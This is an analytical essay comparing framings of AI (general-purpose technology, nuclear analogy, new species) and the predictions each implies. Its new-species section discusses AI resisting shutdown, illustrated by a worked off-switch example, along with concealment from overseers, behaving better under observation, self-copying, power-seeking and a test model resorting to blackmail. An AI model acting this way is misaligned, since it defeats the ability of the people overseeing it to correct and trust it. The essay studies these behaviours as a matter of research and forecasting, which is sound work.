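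*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, includes several objections to Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner argued that it works only in retrospect, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can make an informed estimate by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. David Kang argued that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the US economy in size. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. This reply defends his definition of power, but Kang's arithmetic still matters to anyone who cares mainly about total output.

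In the early evidence, which country leads also depends on the measure. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), cites a Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI in November 2025, compared with 15.4% in China, though China still had far more users. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) accepts that deployment decides the contest but suggests that China may be years ahead because it has put AI into factories, ports and power grids. Ding's theory concerns use across the whole economy, so neither a count of chatbot users nor a list of showcase industries tests it well.

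### Where it parts from the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor's chain from invention to diffusion draws heavily on this literature, but their claim that people can stay in control of AI does not. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition doesn't include control, so AI could still be a general-purpose technology if AI agents pursued aims of their own, as long as it spread to every sector, improved each year and prompted new inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about control if such agents escaped ordinary safeguards, but that wouldn't stop AI from meeting the definition.

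The definition also allows for much faster growth than the economists expect. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that recursive self-improvement is the main reason to doubt the comparison with earlier technologies, since cars, for example, never redesigned themselves. If AI did improve itself, the better AI would be, in the economists' terms, one of the complementary inventions that AI makes possible.

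Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a 2017 paper on AI and growth, treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They also consider what happens if machines take over research. Better technology then speeds up the search for still better technology, and in some versions of their model growth becomes explosive. Suppose, for example, that output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with the time halving at each step. However many doublings there are, together they take less than 40 years. But if some essential tasks resist automation, they could prevent such an explosion by limiting growth, however productive everything else becomes. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore compatible with both explosive growth and a slow rise like the one that followed electricity.

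### What the framing predicts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected AI to affect growth significantly after a lag, and Ding expects the lag to last decades. Two further predictions can be inferred from the framing: firms that invest heavily in AI may at first show disappointing productivity, and the later gains should appear in most sectors. The timing is much less certain because it depends on when the count starts. Ding counts the four decades of electrification from the first dynamo, while Narayanan and Kapoor count from Edison's first central station. For AI, the count could start with the neural-network breakthroughs of 2012 or with ChatGPT in 2022, so a forty-year wait would end in 2052 or 2062. A broad productivity surge by 2030 would contradict the comparison with electricity but would fit the definition of a general-purpose technology well.

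The definition of a general-purpose technology does not cover accidents, so any prediction about incidents is an inference. Incidents should increase with use and occur in many sectors. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, comes closest to making this prediction in print. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are unavoidable in complex, tightly connected systems, and argues that countries able to absorb such failures will gain more from AI over time. The framing gives no reason to expect that AI systems will resist their operators, or that they won't.

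Continuing improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, but it may come smoothly or in bursts, so a jump in AI capability would not show whether the analogy holds. Ding goes further and rejects the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a permanent lead within a few years. If a country did gain such a lead, his account of the race would be wrong.

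Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. This suggests that advanced AI will spread across borders fairly easily, and that countries will differ more in how well they use it than in whether they have it. Ding also predicted in 2023 that the American lead in AI capabilities should last, partly because China had difficulty obtaining advanced chips. His theory does not depend on that prediction, because a country can come out ahead in the long run with technology that others invented.

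## The case for comparing AI to nuclear technology

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually expect the race to have a finish line, which Ding's marathon does not obviously have. They think the first country to cross it could gain a lead its rivals cannot make up. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that this analogy has become the dominant one in American policy debate. She cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire advanced AI.

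The analogy has three main versions. Some people see AI as a weapon that could overturn the balance of power, and others see it as a hazard that needs international inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the nuclear power industry. Evidence against one version may not apply to the others.

### A weapon that shifts the balance of power

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), develops the weapon comparison most fully. Its argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A country that began one might turn a small lead into superintelligence before anyone caught up, then invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. No promise of restraint would reassure those rivals, so they would threaten to sabotage the project while they still could. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual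 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the parallel "pedagogical" and base their case on the features of AI. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds. MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

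Most critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that AI development has no clear red lines and that states could not easily see a rival's progress or identify a saboteur. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the description of the rivalry but argues that the red lines are impossible to monitor. Researchers at RAND add that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because it would lose its programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged.

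Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works even if the victim never learns who did it, and that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection. They answer the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months to years. A slower recursion gives rivals time to interfere, but it also gives them time to catch up, which weakens the argument because it depends entirely on a lead they cannot close.

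In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the American position in mid-2026 to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. China had nothing comparable. Ferguson fears that China might act before the gap widens, perhaps by asserting control over trade with Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He wants an arms control agreement to reduce that danger.

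He calls his analogy imperfect, and one of his figures shows why. Anthropic expected other developers, including those of open-source models, to match Mythos within six to 18 months, which is much less time than the American atomic monopoly lasted. This is one of the few dated predictions in this literature, and even the longer period ends in 2027.

### A hazard that needs inspectors

The best-known proposal for international inspection is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's leaders. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that an authority like the IAEA oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for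 compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects.

The proposal exempts developers below the threshold from licences and audits, because OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. OpenAI also suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

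In the same document, OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would be very hard, partly because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is rising rapidly. If so, a threshold based on computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous projects as developers learned to build equally capable systems with less computing power. A threshold based on capability would avoid that problem but bring a growing number of developers under inspection.

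OpenAI returned to these ideas in 2026. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the company's new plan for international coordination in September. Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for global standards at the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

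A coalition led by one country may face the same objection as the Baruch Plan of the 1940s. Under that plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. One study that Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

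### An industry like nuclear power

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into careless AI adoption, just as countries never raced to build nuclear power stations. They reason that a company can often leave customers or neighbours to suffer the consequences of its accidents, but a country that lets its hospitals adopt unsafe AI mostly harms its own people.

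The argument covers only accidents with otherwise harmless civilian systems, so it leaves out cyberattacks on other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win. In 2025 they saw a race to develop models but no race to deploy them haphazardly.

They don't forecast a backlash against AI, so the prediction that one bad accident would set adoption back for years is an inference from their analogy. Bhardwaj comes closer to making that prediction in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow, and urges them to regulate themselves before they lose credibility. He recommends the nuclear industry as a model. Ferguson notes that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island,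 every American nuclear utility joined a new safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

The power-station comparison is weakest where it treats damage as local. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one fault can appear in thousands of organisations at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They treat this as a reason to prevent such concentration of power, but it also shows a limit of the analogy.

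### What the versions predict

| | Weapon | Hazard under inspection | Industry like nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps | A leap once AI systems do AI research unaided | Much greater danger above some level of capability, with or without a leap | None implied |
| Incidents | Few but very large, with near misses | Few but very large, with near misses that inspectors might catch | Mostly local accidents |
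| Proliferation | Slow, because states can guard the chips | Slow enough for inspectors to keep track of the leading projects | Many operators |
| Adoption | Little implied about civilian use | Free below the threshold | Steady until a serious accident, then years of delay |
| State control | Governments direct or closely guard the leading projects | An international authority supervises them | National regulators license operators |

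Most of these entries are inferences. *Superintelligence Strategy* does predict that states will threaten sabotage, but gives no date. OpenAI's proposal describes institutions the company thought the world would probably need, but doesn't predict that governments would create them.

Hendrycks and Khoja predict a leap only from a recursion, which they distinguish from research in which AI merely assists people, so steady progress under human direction would not refute their prediction. If a company handed its research entirely to AI systems and progress continued at the old rate for several years, that would be strong evidence against it.

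Near misses are a better test of the prediction about incidents than years without a disaster, which are weak evidence when disasters are rare. Near misses should be more common and so provide evidence sooner, if people agree beforehand on what counts as one. A study in Hatz's review draws on practice in nuclear power and aviation to recommend that AI developers settle in advance which events they must report.

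### What scholars take from nuclear history

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed address four problem areas. Those on the early development of transformative technologies mostly study the 1930s and 1940s. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them little time.

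Works on international security and strategy tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since most AI is not a weapon. One models a technology race by combining the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of patent competition. In its model, spending on safety can increase the total risk, because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner.

Studies of international institutions often discuss the IAEA, but they mostly stress its limits as a model, including its mixed record of enforcement. The researcher Mauricio Baker nevertheless argues that states could make AI treaties no harder to verify than treaties they have managed before, if they develop the methods early and focus on chips.

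Research on domestic safety regulation is the most optimistic. It borrows the rule that an operator must show its risks stay below a set limit before proceeding. It also examines nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires the operator to carry insurance.

Hatz finds the analogy useful in three ways, none of which requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. It supplies concepts for thinking about deterrence, provides examples of policies that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. These are good reasons to draw on nuclear history when making policy, but they do little to support the analogy as a forecast, because Cold War concepts could help diplomats even if AI's development looked nothing like the bomb's.

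### Which objections defeat a prediction

The strongest objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI models can be copied digitally. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and report that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the computing power for building AI models. But anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it, so controlling access to chips cannot keep a capability scarce after a model with that capability becomes public. The analogy still supports a narrower prediction, that few organisations will be able to train the most capable model of the day.

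Even that depends on how well controls on chips can limit AI, as controls on uranium limit nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that chip controls can do this. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that present AI systems have no threshold like the one for nuclear weapons. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old weapon changes the country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow, however, that superintelligence might create a threshold.

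The difficulty of detecting AI progress mainly undermines policies based on the nuclear comparison. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. If he is right, inspectors would miss violations and threats of sabotage would be less dependable, but AI would be no less dangerous. It also weakens one prediction, that rivals will stop a recursion in time, because they cannot stop a project they have not noticed.

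Private companies own the leading AI systems, which refutes the expectation that governments would build them, as they built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Private ownership is still consistent with the expectation that AI would be licensed, since private utilities run licensed reactors. Gibbons finds a useful similarity between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies, whose decisions to release AI models are similarly consequential.

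An important difference, she adds, is that a released model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it. This weakens the prediction of few but very large accidents, because many users with different aims should cause many incidents of different sizes. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, similarly rejects the comparison with the sudden effects of a nuclear strike. This objection applies less to accidents with systems that companies have not yet released.

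AI is a general-purpose technology, which defeats proposals to control all of it as states control enriched uranium. This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's proposal, which exempts everything below the threshold. AI's range of uses also weakens the prediction of a lasting backlash. A country that gives up nuclear power can get its electricity from coal or gas. After a disaster with AI in hospitals, the public might reject medical AI for years while programmers and accountants kept using the same models.

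## The case for AI as a new species

Electricity and uranium have no aims, so comparing AI to them implies that people will decide what AI does. Those who see AI as a new species reject this and doubt that humans could stay in charge of something more capable than themselves.

### Who uses the word

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only because humans let them. Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. He usually writes of machines rather than a species, although his article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes The Economist on the arrival of "a second intelligent species".

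The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out what he calls the "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it the most succinct argument for AI risk, though "very far from airtight logic". Iskander Rehman writes in Engelsberg Ideas that superintelligence would be far more than a general-purpose technology and would mark the birth of a new species. Yudkowsky and Soares referred to a new species in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, but in their book they warn of a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences".

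Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a milder case in a 2024 TED talk. He proposed thinking of AI as "a new digital species" because the word "tool" implies complete human control. He warned against taking the metaphor too literally, and ended by saying that AI "isn't a new species at all", since it distils what humans have created. He predicted that every person, organisation and town would have a digital companion, which is mainly a forecast of adoption.

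Critics apply the word "species" more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat AI as akin to a separate species. That description includes people who would use other words. In an Oxford lecture published in *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, denies that AI can be treated as a normal technology and calls it "more grown than made", but he still describes it as a tool that might become independent.

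### From training to loss of control

Ngo argues that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, that it will consist of autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, that those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the agents will then gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that people will build such AI and least confident that it will have such goals.

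The argument depends heavily on the second step, that AI systems will have long-term goals. If, for illustration, the four steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of about 30%. Lowering only the second probability to 0.2 reduces the total to about 10%.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Long projects run into obstacles, so a system must persist and find ways around them to finish. MIRI considers this essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win, without any humanlike desire. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, so on this account they will build goal-directed systems whether or not they intend to.

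Researchers agree less about where harmful goals would come from. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell expected people to supply them by giving a machine a fixed objective that left out something they cared about. MIRI expects training to instil goals that nobody chose, much as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once junk food existed. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell gave a third account, in which a model that learns to imitate people acquires human goals and pursues them for itself. He cited chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them. The first account predicts harm from systems that follow their instructions exactly, while the other two predict behaviour that no instruction explains.

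The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these intermediate goals to refueling, which almost all drivers need to do, whatever their destination. An agent can seldom achieve anything after it is shut down, can usually achieve more with more resources, and will probably not achieve its current goal if its developers give it a new one.

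Suppose an AI system would finish a job 90% of the time if left running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off midway. Its overall chance of success is then 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, so a system that judged actions only by their effect on the job would disable it, even without any fear of death. If training had also given the system a strong enough aversion to overriding its operators, it would leave the switch alone.

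Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about incentives, which other things the system has learned may outweigh. As a remedy, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and so have reason to accept being switched off. Some researchers have tried to establish the danger with formal theorems, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much these prove.

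Greater capability makes the incentives more dangerous, because a system has to understand its situation before it can evade its overseers. MIRI doubts that AI will stay near human level for long, pointing out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. But Go has fixed rules and instant feedback, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at running a company or a laboratory.

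Humans could then lose control gradually. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads. AI agents meet these conditions when companies adapt them to different purposes, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. In his fictional example, a firm first gives an AI detailed instructions for its advertisements. After a good year, the firm just asks for a new campaign, and later it gives the AI bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to win business.

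The agents that spread furthest would be what Hendrycks calls selfish, meaning that they gain influence at people's expense, with or without bad intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build a successor that is more intelligent but less well understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more sudden loss. They argue that a superintelligence would have reason to seem harmless until it could survive without human help, and then to act quickly, since a slow plan would give people more chances to interfere. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not soon respond aggressively.

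### Behaviour to look for

Most of these claims concern superintelligence or *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at least as well, faster and more cheaply. But incentives to avoid shutdown or gather resources should apply to any agent capable enough to recognise them, which gives five predictions about earlier systems.

| Behaviour | What would support the framing | What would count against it |
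|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | Agents block a shutdown that would stop them finishing a task, although nobody told them to resist | Agents almost always comply, even when resistance would work |
| Concealment | Agents hide actions from overseers when disclosure would cost them their goal | Agents report such actions reliably, and inspection of their internal workings confirms the reports |
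| Copying and acquisition | Agents copy themselves, or collect money, computing power or access that the task doesn't call for | Agents leave such resources alone even when they could easily take them |
| Different conduct under observation | Agents behave better when they detect a test | Agents misbehave equally often in tests and in real use that developers monitor covertly |
| Growth with capability | More capable models do these things more often or more skilfully | The behaviours stay flat or decline over several generations, in real use as well as in tests |

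Parts of this list come from people who view AI as a new species. Hendrycks predicted that the most successful agents would deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that a superintelligence would act covertly and copy itself, and MIRI expects deception to become a more serious problem as AI improves. They gave no dates or rates, so the conditions in the right-hand column are inferences.

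A single instance of any of these behaviours is weak evidence. An agent might ignore a shutdown because it misread the command, or because it was imitating a story about a rogue machine. A good experiment would vary whether the shutdown comes before or after the agent finishes its task. If the agent resists only when a shutdown would stop it finishing, instrumental convergence explains the pattern better than misreading does.

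Growth in deception with capability is the most diagnostic of the five. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard deception by models as an engineering problem, should expect it to decline as developers work on it. However, a falling rate in tests could also mean that models have become better at hiding deception. MIRI warns that training a model not to have dangerous-looking thoughts may only hide them, so evidence from real use and from models' internal workings matters more than test scores alone.

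### Adoption, incidents, jumps and proliferation

Hendrycks's version has the clearest implications for adoption. He expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand AI more decisions with less supervision, and he expects those that hold back to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because they think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Comparing firms could test this before anyone builds strong AGI. If firms that supervise their agents closely keep outperforming firms that don't, competition isn't having the effect Hendrycks expects. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies almost nothing about adoption, since a superintelligence could be just as dangerous whether 5% or 95% of offices used its predecessors.

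If AI is like a new species, incidents should include agents acting against their operators' wishes in pursuit of a goal, as well as ordinary malfunctions. There should also be a period of clumsy attempts. MIRI notes that the first systems to try deceiving their evaluators are bad at it, which leads some observers to dismiss the behaviour as harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an immature AI might act too early because it feared people were about to build a rival. If several generations of highly capable agents made no such attempts, that would count against the framing. A decline after a period of clumsy attempts would be harder to interpret.

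MIRI predicts that AI will pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. That range is too wide to test soon. Clark predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. If he is right, that would support the expectation of rapid progress but not the claim that AI has aims of its own, since a system could design a better model because its operators asked for one.

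Most versions of the argument also don't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so steady progress is not evidence against them. Ngo treats the speed of development as one of several things that affect the outcome, along with how well people cooperate, how well they understand AI systems and how tightly they constrain them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they matured.

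Proliferation matters most in Hendrycks's argument. He argues that more developers would mean more varied agents and stronger selection among them, and that if some developers build altruistic AI, less altruistic agents from others will outcompete it. He doesn't predict how fast capabilities will spread. Yudkowsky and Soares expect eventual concentration, because a superintelligence would try to prevent rivals, but that also implies little about how many companies will have advanced models in 2027. Unlike the other analogies, the species analogy includes systems that spread by copying themselves without anyone's permission.

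### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, objected that natural selection gave animals a will to survive, whereas AI comes from training and has no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replied that survival would be a subgoal of almost any objective, so nobody has to build it in. MIRI had made a similar argument in its 2014 technical research agenda. It saw no reason to expect a human lust for power in AI, but argued that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

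Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expand on the difference between training and evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter of a model directly. The three authors compare it to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both favour simple solutions that work well enough, which may not match what the trainers wanted.

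Barnett and colleagues make the stronger case on whether an AI's goals will be wildly unpredictable. Their point is weaker against instrumental convergence, which requires only a goal that leaves out some human interest. It also largely fails to address Hendrycks's argument, because the selection he describes happens when customers choose among finished agents.

Another objection is that language models imitate people, so their misconduct is human, not alien. Yudkowsky and Soares use "alien drives" to explain cases such as a model resorting to blackmail in a test and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that both behaviors are thoroughly human. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but human motives are hardly reassuring in something much more powerful than any person. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes the worry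 about alien drives seriously but finds it less pressing for systems of intermediate capability. He argues that people don't need to give AI long-term goals that would remain safe if it pursued them to the extreme.

Imitation also makes a model's words weak evidence of hostility or friendliness. A model may threaten people because its training text describes threats, or profess friendship because its developers rewarded friendly answers.

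The hardest dispute is over whether today's systems can test the argument at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can try out safety methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time once it is. MIRI adds that giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, would not show whether they would abuse real power. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle range in which, like Microsoft, it is too powerful to switch off easily but could not take over the world. They argue that people could find and correct problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also object that a theory with no predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable.

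Suppose a test has a 5% chance of revealing serious misconduct if the new-species framing is right and a 1% chance if a rival is. Finding misconduct would favour the framing by 5 to 1, while a clean result would favour the rival by only 1.04 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably take one bad result seriously and give little weight to one clean result. But a hundred clean results would favour the rival by about 60 to 1 if the tests were independent. They would not be independent if the model could recognise tests and behaved well in all of them, so much of this dispute depends on whether AI systems behave differently when observed.

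## Attempts to state rival predictions and grade them

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop attended by both sides of the argument over how fast AI will change the world. Sayash Kapoor came from the normal-technology side and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. For two days they and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for predictions about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

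Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor revised with Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two views overlap because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to remain a normal technology until it comes close to strong AGI. They reason that automating one part of a job or a research project mostly moves the bottleneck to another part. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years, which is a firmer deadline than any in their original essay.

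### The shared predictions against 2026

Both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible, but did not say it was likely, that a single system would do so by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress since then has been quick. In spring 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that scores on most major benchmarks had started to approach the maximum. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, reached 94% by September.

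High benchmark scores do little to settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of the ability to do a job, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agrees that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

The prediction about everyday tasks is harder to get wrong, because it is only that neither camp would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of task by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where to find the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to fix one of these errors. A single trial cannot establish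 a failure rate, but both camps had this sort of lapse in mind.

Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. As a general claim about discovery, that prediction failed in 2026, more than two years early. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September of that year, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A narrower version of the prediction could still hold, since laboratory science also needs experiments and people still chose many of the mathematical problems. Because both camps made the same mistake, it provides very little evidence about which of them is right.

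### The promised metrics

The six men ended their essay by promising to work together on metrics that would show early whether the world was heading for something like *AI 2027* or "AI as Normal Technology". Each camp has since published its own indicators.

Narayanan and Kapoor's group concentrates on whether AI can do research without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a *shadow evaluation*.

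The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When criticised, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

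The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one position in this debate and say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on future tests. No member of the *AI 2027* team was an author of this test.

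AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists different indicators to watch: how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies, how much those companies earn, and the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. Both groups could be proved right by their own indicators, because agents might greatly speed up engineering at an AI company and still fail every shadow evaluation.

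Kapoor and Narayanan explain why by citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI makes half of the work of AI research a hundred times faster and doesn't change the other half. A project that took 100 days now takes 50.5, so research goes only about twice as fast. A doubling of speed therefore fits both views, but *AI 2027* predicts that the speed-up will keep growing, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the work that AI hasn't sped up to limit it.

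### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Its models take over all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and included many figures so that others could check their predictions.

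The writers of *AI 2027* considered 2027 the single most likely year for strong AGI, but never more likely than not. Their median estimates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely because strong AGI could arrive decades late but not decades early. The story's details are even less certain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story acquire. Some of the story was bound to be wrong, so just counting its errors would reveal little.

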